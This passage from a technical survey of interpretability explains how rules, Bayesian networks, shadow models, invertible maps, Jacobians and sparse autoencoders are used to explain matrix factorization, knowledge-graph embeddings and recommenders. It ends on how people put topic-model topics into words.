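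Sánchez and colleagues computed this probability for every cell and counted the cell as true if the probability was at least 0.5, and as false otherwise. This gave them 4,111 relations, which the proxies treat as yes-or-no variables, and 39,864 true facts, an average of fewer than ten per relation. They trained both proxies on these generated facts.

The first proxy is a list of rules with one condition and one conclusion. The rule "professor at ⇒ employee at" means that if the first relation holds between x and y, so does the second. To choose rules, Sánchez and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for two relations a and b is

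PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of rows in which both relations are true. PMI is zero if the relations are true together as often as they would be if they were independent, and positive if they are true together more often. The list contains all 4,086 rules with a score above 0.1. Predictions come from applying the rules to the observed facts, then to the facts those rules produced, until no new facts appear.

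The second proxy is a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows run between variables and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Finding the best graph is infeasible in general with thousands of variables, and approximate searches gave Sánchez and colleagues nothing useful. They therefore allowed each relation at most one incoming arrow, which makes the graph a tree. The best tree is the one whose links have the largest total mutual information, where the mutual information of two relations is

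MI(a, b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

summed over all four combinations of true and false. Prim's algorithm finds this tree, called a maximum spanning tree, by starting from one variable and repeatedly adding the strongest link to a variable not yet in the tree. The probability tables then come from counting, with a small adjustment (smoothing) for rare combinations.

### An example with three relations

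Suppose the model's predictions, after the cut at 0.5, cover 100 pairs of a person and a university.

| Professor at | Employee at | Has office at | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 22 |
| No | Yes | No | 8 |
| No | No | Yes | 4 |
| No | No | No | 46 |

There are 20 professors, 50 employees and 44 people with offices. If being a professor and being an employee were unrelated, both would be true for 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 pairs. Both are actually true for 20 pairs, so their PMI is ln(20/10), or about 0.69.

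| Relations | Both true | Expected if unrelated | PMI | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and employee | 20 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Employee and office | 40 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Professor and office | 18 | 8.8 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Starting from "professor at", Prim's algorithm first adds the link to "employee at", which has higher mutual information (0.16) than the link to "has office at" (0.12). It then adds the link from "employee at" to "has office at". This leaves out the link between "professor at" and "has office at", although it has the highest PMI of the three. The two scores rank the links in opposite orders because PMI counts only the rows where both relations are true, while mutual information also counts the rows where both are false.

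Before smoothing, the tree gives an employee a 40/50 = 0.8 probability of having an office, and a non-employee 4/50 = 0.08. Every professor is an employee, so the tree also gives professors a probability of 0.8, but the true share in the table is 18/20 = 0.9. The tree cannot represent this difference because it has no direct link from "professor at" to "has office at".

All three pairs of relations pass the 0.1 threshold. If the list contains "professor at ⇒ employee at" and "employee at ⇒ has office at", it implies that every professor has an office, which is wrong for two of the 20. But PMI gives the reversed rules the same scores. "Employee at ⇒ professor at" also scores 0.69, although it is true for only 20 of the 50 employees. If the list also included the reversed rules, it would imply that everyone with an office is both an employee and a professor, which is wrong for 26 of the 44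 people with offices.

### How well the two proxies did

The Bayesian network matched the matrix factorization model much better than the rules did. Sánchez and colleagues present this result as precision–recall curves, without a summary score. They suggest that the rules did badly because simple rules are deterministic. For example, their list includes both "play ⇒ win against" and "play ⇒ lose to", so if one team played another, the rules imply that it both won and lost. That may be true of teams that have played each other many times, but not of teams that met once. A Bayesian network can give each outcome an intermediate probability. The extracted network gives "visit to" a probability of 0.74 if "trip to" holds for a pair, and about 0.002 if it does not.

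The rules were more useful for finding faults, such as the false link between "move to" and geographical containment ("move to ⇒ containedby"). Sánchez and colleagues report that the Bayesian network did not contain this link. But its absence is weak evidence about the model, because each relation in a tree can have only one incoming arrow and "containedby" may have been more strongly linked to another relation. The rule is not conclusive either, since they concede that it is unclear how far the rules apply to the original model, given their poor fit. An engineer would have to check the model's "containedby" predictions for pairs with "move to" before trying to correct anything.

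It would also help to check whether the same rule can be mined from the original training data. If so, the fault probably lies in the data; otherwise, the factorization probably introduced it. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

Several design choices make the rules look worse than rules need to be. The clearest example is the symmetric score, since a rule has a direction. A simple alternative is to take the cases where the condition holds and measure the share in which the conclusion also holds. This is 1.0 for "professor at ⇒ employee at" and 0.4 for the reverse. Sánchez and colleagues mention the probability of a rule being true as another possible score, and say they chose the simplest method. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the direction of an arrow in the tree isn't evidence of which relation implies the other. Reversing the arrow between "professor at" and "employee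 at" and recalculating the tables would leave every prediction the same.

PMI also favours rare relations. If two phrases each occur only once among 10,000 pairs, and both occur with the same pair, their PMI is ln 10,000, or about 9.2, compared with 0.69 for the professors and employees. High scores based on a single co-occurrence are a real risk with fewer than ten facts per relation.

Because the model's predictions are cut at 0.5, neither proxy captures its confidence. If the model gave every professor a 0.55 probability of being an employee, the Bayesian network would give a probability of 1. The 0.74 for "visit to" is therefore roughly the share of "trip to" pairs for which "visit to" passed the cut, not the model's average confidence.

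No one tested the proxies on readers. The abstract describes them as "presumably more" descriptive than the original, and the paper ends with the question of how to measure whether a proxy helps with debugging. The two proxies are almost the same length, since the tree has 4,110 links between its 4,111 variables and the list has 4,086 rules. A rule is easier to understand than a link with two probabilities, but with either proxy an engineer would in practice look up only the relations that seem to be causing trouble.

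Fürnkranz (2024) questions the wider habit of equating rules with interpretability. He notes that the 13-page index of a book on rule learning has no entry for understandability, interpretability or comprehensibility. He also argues that longer rules may often be more intuitive than shorter ones. The 2015 rules are as short as possible, and "move to ⇒ containedby" might have been less puzzling if a second condition had shown which kinds of entity it applied to.

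### Rules for knowledge graphs and recommenders

Sanchez, the first author, continued the work with Riedel in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Matrix Factorization Models* (Carmona and Riedel, 2015), using the surname Carmona. They wrote the paper for a December 2015 workshop in Montreal, and it appeared in volume 1583 of the CEUR workshop proceedings. On his website, Sanchez describes the two projects together as extracting rules, decision trees and Bayesian networks to explain how matrix factorization reached particular outputs, including incorrect ones.

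Gusmão and colleagues call the workshop paper the closest work to their own, but note that its setting avoids some difficulties of large knowledge bases. In the 2015 table, all the evidence about a pair of entities is in one row. In a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, the evidence for someone's religion may be in facts about their parents or spouse. Gusmão and colleagues explained TransE, an embedding model that represents each entity and relation as a vector. TransE accepts a fact if the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector. Sánchez and colleagues computed every possible fact, but even the smaller dataset used by Gusmão and colleagues has 39 billion, too many for that approach.

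They therefore used random walks to find paths between the two entities of each fact, and trained a logistic regression for each relation to predict TransE's answers from the paths. In one example, the regression predicts that Francis II of the Two Sicilies was a Roman Catholic. Having a parent of that religion adds 2.456 to the score, links through a spouse add 1.946 and 1.913, and the constant term is 1.017. The sigmoid turns the total of 7.332 into a probability of 0.9993, and TransE also accepts the fact. In another example, the regression gives a 0.65 probability that the film-maker Guru Dutt was a war correspondent. TransE rejects this, so the rules behind the 0.65 cannot explain TransE's answer.

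The paths can run through known facts or through facts that TransE predicts. Known facts gave higher fidelity on average, although Gusmão and colleagues had expected predicted facts to do better because both sides of the comparison would then come from the same model. With known facts, the proxy agreed with TransE on 73.3% of test cases from FB13, a dataset drawn from the Freebase knowledge base, and on 86.6% of those from another dataset, NELL186. The NELL186 explanations had about 105 rules on average.

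For about half of the test cases, the walks found no path, and the proxy's answer came from the constant term alone. Gusmão and colleagues also report fidelity for the cases with at least one path, which was 80.5% on FB13 and 87.0% on NELL186. These figures imply that fidelity on the remaining cases was about 64% on FB13 and 86% on NELL186. On NELL186, the proxy therefore matched TransE almost as often without a path as with one. The absence of a path can be informative, because false facts often connect unrelated entities, but it is a poor explanation for about half of all predictions.

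Whether a readable model could replace TransE depended on the dataset. On FB13, TransE classified 82.6% of facts correctly and the proxy 73.4%, while the same kind of readable model trained on the original labels classified only 56.6% correctly. As with TREPAN's trees, the readable model was more accurate when trained to imitate the original model than when trained on the labels, but it was still much less accurate than the original. On NELL186, the proxy was more accurate than TransE, at 89.1% against 86.4%, and the version trained on the labels reached 90.4%. Gusmão and colleagues advise using the readable model for both prediction and explanation in such a case. TransE would then need to be described only if it was already in use.

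*Explanation Mining* (Peake and Wang, 2018) applied the idea to recommendations by training association rules, of the form "people who have A and B also tend to have C", on the output of a matrix factorization recommender. Peake and Wang report high fidelity on an industry dataset with no loss of recommendation accuracy. A table of users and products resembles the 2015 table of entity pairs and relations, but the rules are easier to present to the person they concern, who knows whether they have A and B.

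Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, asked whether the 2015 rules were too general. Those rules apply to any x and y, so they cannot express "someone with US nationality speaks English". Galárraga allowed rules to name particular entities and compared them with general rules on three embedding models. The main measure is the chance that the proxy ranks a random fact the model accepts above a random fact it rejects, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On fb15k-237, a benchmark with 237 relations, general rules scored between 0.66 and 0.72, while rules that could name entities scored between 0.93 and 0.98.

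The improvement comes with a much longer description. For TransE, the number of rules rose from about 1,000 to 193,000, of which 134,000 had some weight in the proxy. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the two averages appear to include different relations. For one model, general rules covered only 18 relations and the more specific ones covered 58. The result did not carry over to wn18rr, a graph of word meanings with 11 relations. No general rules could be found there, and specific ones learned from the whole graph scored 0.55 for one model and 0.51 for another.

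Galárraga also tried learning separate rules for different regions of the graph. In one version, he grouped facts whose entities had similar latent vectors, which makes that version partly decompositional. In another, he used only the facts that shared an entity with the fact being explained. Restricting the region usually helped the specific rules on fb15k-237 but lowered the main score of the general ones, perhaps because general patterns need more varied examples. Polleti and Cozman also developed a local method for explaining single predictions made by knowledge-graph embeddings.

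Some rules are informative even without a high overall score. For example, "profession is author ⇒ gender is male" shows that an embedding model reproduces a bias in its data, which Galárraga connects with the known gender bias of Wikipedia. He also suggests that TransE and another model rely on different information, because the rules for TransE infer US nationality from birth in Chicago, the rules for the other model infer it from having lived in Brooklyn, and the two models share rules for only three of 47 relations. This conclusion is less secure, since with so many overlapping rules, a small difference in the predictions may be enough to change which of them the mining procedure selects.

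In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) took up the question about readers that the 2015 paper left open. They start from a matrix factorization constrained to be readable, including an explicit representation of user types. They use a language model to turn its contents into explanations for users, then evaluate those explanations in a user study. Explaining the factorization directly removes the need for a proxy that imitates the recommender, but the language model's text can still misstate what the factors contributed, and users' ratings would not reveal the error.

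### The same answers for other reasons

The main objection to all these proxies is Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a proxy can make the same predictions as the model for different reasons. Matrix factorization is a clear example, because the model calculates each relation separately from the entity pair's vector and never derives one relation from another.

Suppose "professor at" has the vector (1, 0) and "employee at" has (1, 1). A sigmoid exceeds 0.5 when its input is positive, so after thresholding at 0.5, a relation is true for a pair whenever the dot product of their vectors is positive. The pair (1, 0.5) scores 1 and 1.5, which fits the rule "professor at ⇒ employee at". The pair (1, −2) scores 1 and −1, which breaks it. A vector that breaks the rule exists unless the two relation vectors point in the same direction, in which case the reverse rule also holds. A one-way rule can therefore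 hold in this model only because no pair in the current data has a vector that breaks it, and it may fail when a new pair is added.

Defenders of proxies can reply that describing a model's behaviour is often enough. Galárraga gives the example of benchmark datasets that stored many facts twice, once in each direction, as in "feline is a more general term than cat" and "cat is a more specific term than feline". Embedding models scored well on them partly by learning to reverse facts, so researchers overestimated the models. A rule linking the two relations could have exposed the problem early, regardless of how the models reversed facts internally. But a description of behaviour does not help a user who wants to know why the model made a particular prediction.

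Another response is to demand proof that the rules and the model agree. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) objects that researchers often claim "without justification" that extracted rules approximate or explain a model. Agreement requires that, from any starting set of facts, the rules are both sound, meaning the model predicts every fact they derive, and complete, meaning they derive every fact the model predicts. The rule "play ⇒ win against" is unsound if the model accepts "play" and rejects "win against" for even one pair. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) adds that the lack of such guarantees matters most where people rely on the extracted rules for safety.

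Sound and complete rules could replace the model without changing any prediction, which is the strongest sense in which rules can stand in for it. They could still reach those predictions by a different method, just as looking up a product in a multiplication table differs from repeated addition. Proving that the rules are sound and complete also requires knowledge of the model's structure, because black-box queries can never cover an unlimited range of inputs.

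Another option is to change the model so that the rules fit it better. *Global Explanations with Decision Rules* trains a black-box model and its rules together, with the rules constraining the model during training. Tao and colleagues go further and use rules to build the latent factors. However, co-training may produce a different model than training without the constraint would.

For a model already in use, the most direct response is to test whether a rule describes the reasons for the model's predictions. If "professor at ⇒ employee at" describes why the model predicts that someone is an employee, then deleting "professor at" from that person's row and refitting the row's vector should lower the probability of "employee at". If the probability stays the same, the prediction had another basis, even if the rule is correct for every pair in the table. Galárraga acknowledges that his rules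 "do not shed light on causality". He proposes to study how entities, relations and the latent components themselves affect the predictions, which would require looking inside the model.

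## Can each latent factor be expressed in features people already understand?

The rules and Bayesian networks in the previous section imitate a recommender's predictions but don't explain its factors. An analyst who has the trained model can also look for known features that predict each factor's value. If factor 1 is high for science fiction films and low for the rest, the analyst can replace it with "science fiction" in the rating formula without retraining the recommender.

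### Replacing factors with film attributes

Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, developed this idea for matrix factorization and called it Latent Factor Interpretation. The recommender has already given each film a number vⱼ for every factor j, and each user a matching number uⱼ. Datta and colleagues collect readable attributes of each film, such as its genre and director, from the film database IMDB and from DBTropes, a machine-readable copy of a website about storytelling conventions. For each factor they train a function fⱼ that predicts vⱼ from the film's attributes a. They then put the predictions into the rating formula:

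rating = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ ≈ Σⱼ uⱼfⱼ(a).

The user's numbers stay as the recommender learned them. Datta and colleagues call the new formula a shadow model, and they concede that it is more complex than the original. Its advantage is that its inputs are things people know about, so one can ask how much each input matters. To measure this, they redraw one attribute at random from the whole catalogue, keep the film's other attributes fixed, and take the average drop in the rating:

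influence of attribute k = E[rating(a) − rating(a with k redrawn)].

Suppose a recommender has two factors, and the trained predictors are

f₁ = 0.6 + 1.0 × (science fiction) + 0.4 × (set in space)
f₂ = 1.0 − 0.4 × (science fiction) + 0.8 × (family film),

where each attribute is 1 if the film has it and 0 if not. A science fiction film set in space, and not made for families, has f₁ = 2.0 and f₂ = 0.6. User A has the vector (1.5, 1), so the shadow model predicts 1.5 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.6 stars. If the film were not science fiction, the prediction would be 2.5. When 20% of films in the catalogue are science fiction, 80% of the redraws remove the attribute, and its influence is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 stars. User B, with the vector (0.5, 2), gets a prediction of 2.2 stars for the same film.

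| Attribute | Share of films that have it | Influence for user A | Influence for user B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction: yes | 20% | +0.88 | −0.24 |
| Set in space: yes | 10% | +0.54 | +0.18 |
| Family film: no | 25% | −0.20 | −0.40 |

Both users can read their column without knowing about factors. However, the 0.88 stars is an influence inside the shadow model. The real recommender was trained only on ratings, so changing the film's genre in a database would not change its prediction. The shadow model keeps the recommender's step from factors to ratings, but its step from attributes to factors is a statistical association that Datta and colleagues added.

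An attribute that is only correlated with a factor can be mistaken for the factor's meaning. Suppose factor 1 really follows spending on special effects, which the metadata do not record. Expensive effects are common in science fiction, so f₁ will rely on the genre, and users will read that the film got its stars because of its genre. Redrawing attributes doesn't reveal the mistake, because it only shows which attributes f₁ uses. A better check is to list the films for which f₁ and v₁ differ most. If they are mostly cheap science fiction and expensive war films, the analyst has a good clue that the missing attribute is spending.

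With ordinary least-squares predictors, rotating all the vectors rotates the predictors too, and the shadow ratings stay the same. This isn't guaranteed with decision trees, because a tree fitted to a mixture of two factors may split on different attributes from trees fitted to the two separately. The explanation can therefore depend on which rotation training happened to produce.

### Tests on real and simulated ratings

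Datta and colleagues tried the method on MovieLens 20M, a public dataset of about 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 people. They measured the shadow model's average error on the factors and on the final ratings. Trees beat linear predictors on both, and by much more on the ratings. As the number of factors grew, linear predictors got better on the factors but worse on the ratings, perhaps because small biases add up across factors. If 50 predictors were each 0.02 too high, a user with a weight of 1 on every factor would get a rating one star too high.

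The most accurate shadow model overall used 50 factors and trees five levels deep. A model with 20 factors and shallower trees came second in accuracy on the factors, while one with 12 factors came second on the ratings. The example above shows how factor error and rating error can differ. If the film's real vector is (2.1, 0.5), both predictors are off by 0.1. The errors nearly cancel for user A, whose predicted rating is off by 0.05, but user B's is off by 0.15. Average factor errors are also hard to compare between models of different sizes, because spreading a rating over 50 factors may make the numbers in each smaller.

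To check whether the influences match users' tastes, Datta and colleagues simulated users. They defined a few preference profiles by film attributes, randomly assigned one to each user, generated ratings, and trained a recommender on those ratings. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the recovered influences matched each user's true profile. For comparison, they scored the same influences against partly and fully randomized profiles.

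| Profiles | Factors in the recommender | True profile | Partly randomized | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0 |

The influences carry some information about the users, but with eight or more profiles they hardly distinguish the right profile from a partly wrong one. With ten profiles, the difference was statistically significant only in a larger sample. The number of attributes changed along with the number of profiles, from 15 in the three-profile test to 40 in the eight-profile tests.

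Some of the shortfall comes from the recommender. Increasing the number of factors from three to eight raised the score from 0.26 to 0.40, and when Datta and colleagues built a factorization by hand to encode the preferences exactly, the method recovered them perfectly. If a recommender failed to learn a user's preferences, a faithful explanation of it should not contain them, so a low score here does not necessarily mean the explanation is unfaithful. Datta and colleagues ran no user study, and they leave open whether real users would find the lists of attributes helpful.

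### Linking factors to outside measurements

Taeb and Chandrasekaran consider all combinations of the factors' effects rather than translating each factor separately, because different fits of the same model can give different factors. Suppose one factor raises the share prices of three companies equally, with effects (1, 1, 1), and another acts like an exchange rate, helping exporters and hurting importers, with effects (0, 1, −1). A different fit might give factors with effects (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Neither resembles the exchange rate's effect, but half their difference is (0, 1, −1). Both fits produce the same set of combinations, so an analyst can check whether the exchange rate's effect is in that set.

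Their method needs measurements of outside variables x, called covariates, which might plausibly be related to the factors. It splits the factors' contribution to the observed measurements y into a part that the covariates predict and a part that they don't:

y = Ax + Bᵤζᵤ + ε.

The leftover factors ζᵤ stay unnamed. The difficulty is to find a split with few dimensions in each part. Taeb and Chandrasekaran work with Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix of y and x together, and solve

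minimise −ℓ(Θ) + λ[γ‖Θ_yx‖* + trace(L)], subject to Θ_y = D − L.

The term ℓ measures how well Θ fits the data. Θ_yx is the block of Θ that connects measurements with covariates, and its rank (the number of independent directions in it) is the number of dimensions the covariates explain. Θ_y, the block for the measurements alone, is a diagonal matrix D, for the noise, minus a matrix L that has no negative eigenvalues and whose rank is the number of leftover factors. Minimizing ranks directly is infeasible, so the formula penalizes the sum of the singular values of Θ_yx, written ‖Θ_yx‖*, and the trace of L. This makes the problem convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Raising γ increases the penalty on links to covariates relative to the penalty on leftover factors.

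To interpret an existing factor model, Taeb and Chandrasekaran try many values of λ and γ. They keep the solutions in which the numbers of explained and leftover dimensions add up to the original number of factors. Then, for each number of explained dimensions, they choose the solution closest to the original model.

They applied this to the monthly returns of 45 large American companies from 1982 to 2016 and to 13 economic covariates, such as inflation and oil imports. A model with ten factors fitted the returns best, and they chose a solution in which the covariates explain two of the ten dimensions. The exchange rate between the euro and the dollar had the greatest weight in these two, at 0.18, followed by government spending at 0.14 and economic growth at 0.11. Mortgage rates had the least, at 0.01. Equal weights would have been about 0.08 each, and the ten covariates outside the top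 three together account for more than half of the total. The two dimensions are therefore blends, and "the exchange rate" would be a poor label for either.

The match with the original model was also loose. Taeb and Chandrasekaran compared the noise part and the factor part of the two models. The worse-matching part was off by 39% with one explained dimension, 40% with two and 47% with three, so they stopped at two.

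When no covariate matches a factor, this method's results show the gap, as with the eight leftover factors out of ten. But you can't tell from the results when a covariate is only correlated with what drives a factor, because A is just the best linear estimate of y from x. Suppose investor confidence drives one factor but nobody has measured it, and the exchange rate has a correlation of 0.6 with confidence and no effect of its own. The model will attribute 0.6² = 36% of the factor's variance to the exchange rate and the other 64% to an unnamed factor. Taeb and Chandrasekaran prove that, with enough data, their program finds the correct number of explained and leftover dimensions if, among other conditions, the covariates and the leftover factors affect the measurements in sufficiently different patterns. The statistical model is then split correctly, but a covariate in the explained part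 may still have no effect of its own.

### An invertible lens

A neural network may represent a familiar property that doesn't correspond to any straight direction. Suppose a variational autoencoder for handwritten digits has two latent coordinates, and the thickness of the pen stroke equals z₁ + z₂². The map from (z₁, z₂) to (z₁ + z₂², z₂) makes thickness a coordinate, which no rotation can do. The map loses no information, because subtracting the square of the second new coordinate from the first recovers z₁. For example, it sends (1, 2) to (5, 2), and 5 − 2² = 1.

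Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, learn such a map from data and describe it as an interpretable lens on an existing model. The map is a normalizing flow, a chain of simple invertible steps. Each step has the form

f(z) = z + u·h(wᵀz + b),

where u and w are vectors, b is a number and h is a nonlinear function. People supply labels s, such as thickness, for a small subset of the examples. Training looks for a new representation z* that accounts for both the old representation and the labels, by maximising

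E[log p(z*) + log p(z | z*) + log p(s | z*) − log q(z* | z, s)],

where q is an approximate posterior over z*. The term p(s | z*) may depend on z* only through a weighted sum of its coordinates. This restriction expresses Adel and colleagues' definition of interpretability, "a simple relationship to something we can understand". For examples without labels, the method treats s as one more latent variable. It can also choose which example a person should label next, by looking for one whose label is uncertain overall even though each possible value of z* would give a confident answer.

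Because the map is invertible, the original model keeps working with z and loses no accuracy. Adel and colleagues tested the lens on digits by fixing the coordinate for thickness and varying the one for the digit's identity. The generated images showed all ten digits at nearly the same thickness. The researchers also scored how well a single coordinate predicts each label through a linear relationship. The lens scored 95.2% on the digits, compared with 83.3% for InfoGAN, a generative model designed to have interpretable variables. On photographs of house numbers and images of chairs, the lens led by only about two points. The comparison favours the lens, since its training rewards the same linear relationship that the score measures. InfoGAN was trained without the labels, and its own style variables replaced them in the scoring.

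If nobody labels the slant of the digits, z* still contains information about slant, but no coordinate has to correspond to it. If all the thick digits among the labelled examples also happen to slant, the lens cannot learn from the labels alone which property to follow. A flexible map can also make visible a property that the model stores but never uses. The generated digits are evidence against this here, because changing a coordinate changed the output as its label predicts. Adel and colleagues also applied the lens to a hidden layer of a network trained on rotated digits. They report, as a preliminary result, only that images with similar orientations looked more alike after the mapping, which leaves open whether the network relies on orientation.

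### Linearizing a deep model

A deep generative model has no table of weights to read, but one can calculate how its output responds to a small change in a latent coordinate. Krishnan and Hoffman, in *Inference & Introspection in Deep Generative Models of Sparse Data*, a 2016 workshop paper, did this for a model of documents. A neural network turns the latent vector z into a probability μ(z) for each word in the vocabulary. They compute the matrix of slopes, known as the Jacobian:

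J(z) = ∂ log μ(z) / ∂z.

The Jacobian matrix has a row for each word and a column for each latent coordinate. If the entry for "orbit" in column 1 is 0.8, raising coordinate 1 by 0.1 multiplies the probability of "orbit" by about e^0.08, an increase of about 8%. In a nonlinear model the entries vary with z, so Krishnan and Hoffman average them over 400 draws of z from the prior. The averaged matrix can be read much like the table of effects in factor analysis.

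Words can be compared by their rows. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the words closest to "zen" included dharma, buddhism, meditation and yoga, and the words listed for "intelligence" were espionage, secrecy, interrogation and counterterrorism. These are only a few examples, with no formal test. Rotation changes the columns but not these comparisons, so a name based on the strongest words in column 1 would still describe an arbitrary axis.

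This method needs no outside attributes because it describes the model using words from the model's own data. It therefore never fails for lack of a matching feature, but the words it lists may have nothing in common that a reader can name. Correlation is still a problem. A word can have a large slope because it tends to appear alongside a subject, as "secrecy" does with espionage.

Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a two-word vocabulary contains "bank", and its probability is symmetric around 0 in some coordinate, at 0.50 when the coordinate is 0 and 0.73 when it is 1 or −1. The slopes on the two sides cancel, so the average slope is zero, and the slope at the centre is also zero. A reader of the table would conclude that the coordinate has nothing to do with "bank".

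In *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017) used the slopes at z = 0, the most probable point under the prior, to count how many latent directions affect the output. With standard training, deeper models of text used only about ten. Improving the approximate posterior during training made them use many more. Krishnan et al. also trained the model on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, where each row of the Jacobian would describe a film.

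*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the use of slopes to sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a few active features out of many. It calculates how the features entering one part of the network affect those leaving it. A full table of these slopes would have about a trillion entries, but so few features are active at once that the calculation is about a million times smaller. Training also pushes most of the remaining slopes towards zero, leaving fewer connections to describe.

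### When the vocabulary is missing

Finding a factor and naming it are separate problems. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, demonstrate this with MatrixFormer, a neural network that fills gaps in tables. They gave it artificial tables built from known factors, with 60% of the entries hidden, and fitted a linear formula to predict each row's factors from the network's internal activity. On rows not used to fit it, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the factors for tables with the fewest factors relative to their size, and 86% for tables of the same size with four times as many. The factors are random numbers, so even a perfect match would not tell us what to call them. In a real table of ratings, the true factors are unknown, so such a formula could not be fitted.

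One response is to collect more attributes. *Improving LLM Interpretability and Performance via Guided Embedding Refinement for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) scores films and users on twelve attributes, including emotional intensity and the complexity of the dialogue. In its case study, one user gave a film five stars and another gave it two. The scores suggest that the first user likes films that, like this one, are moderate on four of the attributes, while the second wants more intensity and complexity, a difference that a list of genres could not express. But a longer list also makes false matches more likely. If an analyst tests 1,000 irrelevant attributes against a factor, and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass.

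A designer who can still train the model may avoid translation by starting each factor as a known feature, as Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2019), in *How to make latent factors interpretable by feeding Factorization machines*, did. For a finished recommender, recent work reverses the order: it first looks for features that seem coherent and then searches for names. Alfasi and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder trained on the film or product vectors alone. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, include the users' vectors as well. Their autoencoder has to reproduce both the vectors and the recommender's predictions, with the error

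α‖e − ẽ‖² + β · average of (ŷ − ỹ)²,

plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Here e is a vector, ŷ is a prediction, and the tildes mark the reconstructed versions. The two terms are close to Datta and colleagues' two measures of a shadow model, but Arviv and colleagues train on them directly.

GPT-4.5, a language model, then named each feature whose most strongly activating items had a clear theme. To check the names, Arviv and colleagues counted how many of the top items have the matching label in the dataset. For matrix factorization on a smaller MovieLens dataset, all of the top 50 films for the "comedy" feature were comedies, while the match for "animation" was 48%. On a music dataset, all of the top ten artists for "country" matched, but only 56% of the top 50 did, so that name fits the highest-ranked artists better than the rest. These figures don't show how many comedies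 fail to activate the comedy feature.

They also found a feature that responds to popular films of every kind, which a list of genres would not include. Some expected features were missing. For example, the matrix factorization model had a feature for adventure films, but a neural recommender trained on the same data did not. The neural recommender may not distinguish adventure films, or the autoencoder's 22 features may have been too few to include one for them.

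A language model can also name a feature after something the recommender could not have learned. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) guards against this when it names features of online shoppers. It shows the language model ten users who activate a feature strongly and ten who don't. Because the shoppers' vectors come only from counts of purchases in each category, the instructions forbid any claim about brands, product titles, prices or the timing of purchases. This rules out "bargain hunter", even if the name seems to fit the ten shoppers. The restriction doesn't help choose between two permitted names. If the same people buy nappies and baby food, a feature that responds to only one of these categories will look like a feature for both.

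## How are topics put into words, and do readers understand them as the model uses them?

A topic consists of a probability for every word in a model's vocabulary, but people usually give it a short label after looking at only the top five to 25 words. Researchers then draw conclusions from the label. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2008 study of papers on language technology that labelled one topic "Classical MT" and another "Statistical MT", where MT stands for machine translation. The study inferred a paradigm shift in the field from these topics but did not explain its choice of labels. The top words for "Classical MT" include japanese, case, dictionary and figure, so another reader might have called the topic "Japanese grammar".

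### One topic, several labels

*PROXANN* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) examines a topic from CTM, a neural topic model trained on 14,000 Wikipedia articles. The topic's eight most probable words are career, hit, games, season, league, baseball, Major League Baseball (which the model treats as one word) and signed. Several of these words would suit any team sport.

An analyst can move the more informative words up the list by comparing each word's probability in the topic with its probability in the whole collection. One common score multiplies the probability in the topic by the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Suppose the first six words have these probabilities:

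| Word | In the topic | In the collection | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| career | 0.030 | 0.0060 | 5 | 0.048 |
| hit | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 10 | 0.058 |
| games | 0.022 | 0.0055 | 4 | 0.030 |
| season | 0.020 | 0.0100 | 2 | 0.014 |
| league | 0.016 | 0.0040 | 4 | 0.022 |
| baseball | 0.014 | 0.0007 | 20 | 0.042 |

The new order is hit, career, baseball, games, league, season. "Baseball" rises from sixth place to third, and "season" drops to last because it is also common in articles on other sports. Ranking by the ratio alone would put "baseball" first, but it would also favour very rare words, such as the surname of a player with a single article. Clustering methods, which group documents without estimating word probabilities, often use a similar score called tf-idf. It multiplies a word's frequency in the cluster by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word.

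The original list shows which words are likely under the model in the topic's documents, while the reweighted list shows how the topic differs from the rest of the collection. "Season" does little to identify the subject, but leaving it out would represent the probabilities less faithfully.

Automatic labelling replaces the list with a phrase. Mei, Shen and Zhai (2007), in *Automatic Labeling of Multinomial Topic Models*, treated the choice of phrase as an optimization problem, solved partly by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the topic's word distribution and that of text around the phrase. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "hit", "season" and "yards", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in the topic. Around "baseball player", their probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and the divergence from the topic is about 0.005. Around "regular season", which is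 also common in articles on American football, they are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and the divergence is 0.26, so "baseball player" is the better label.

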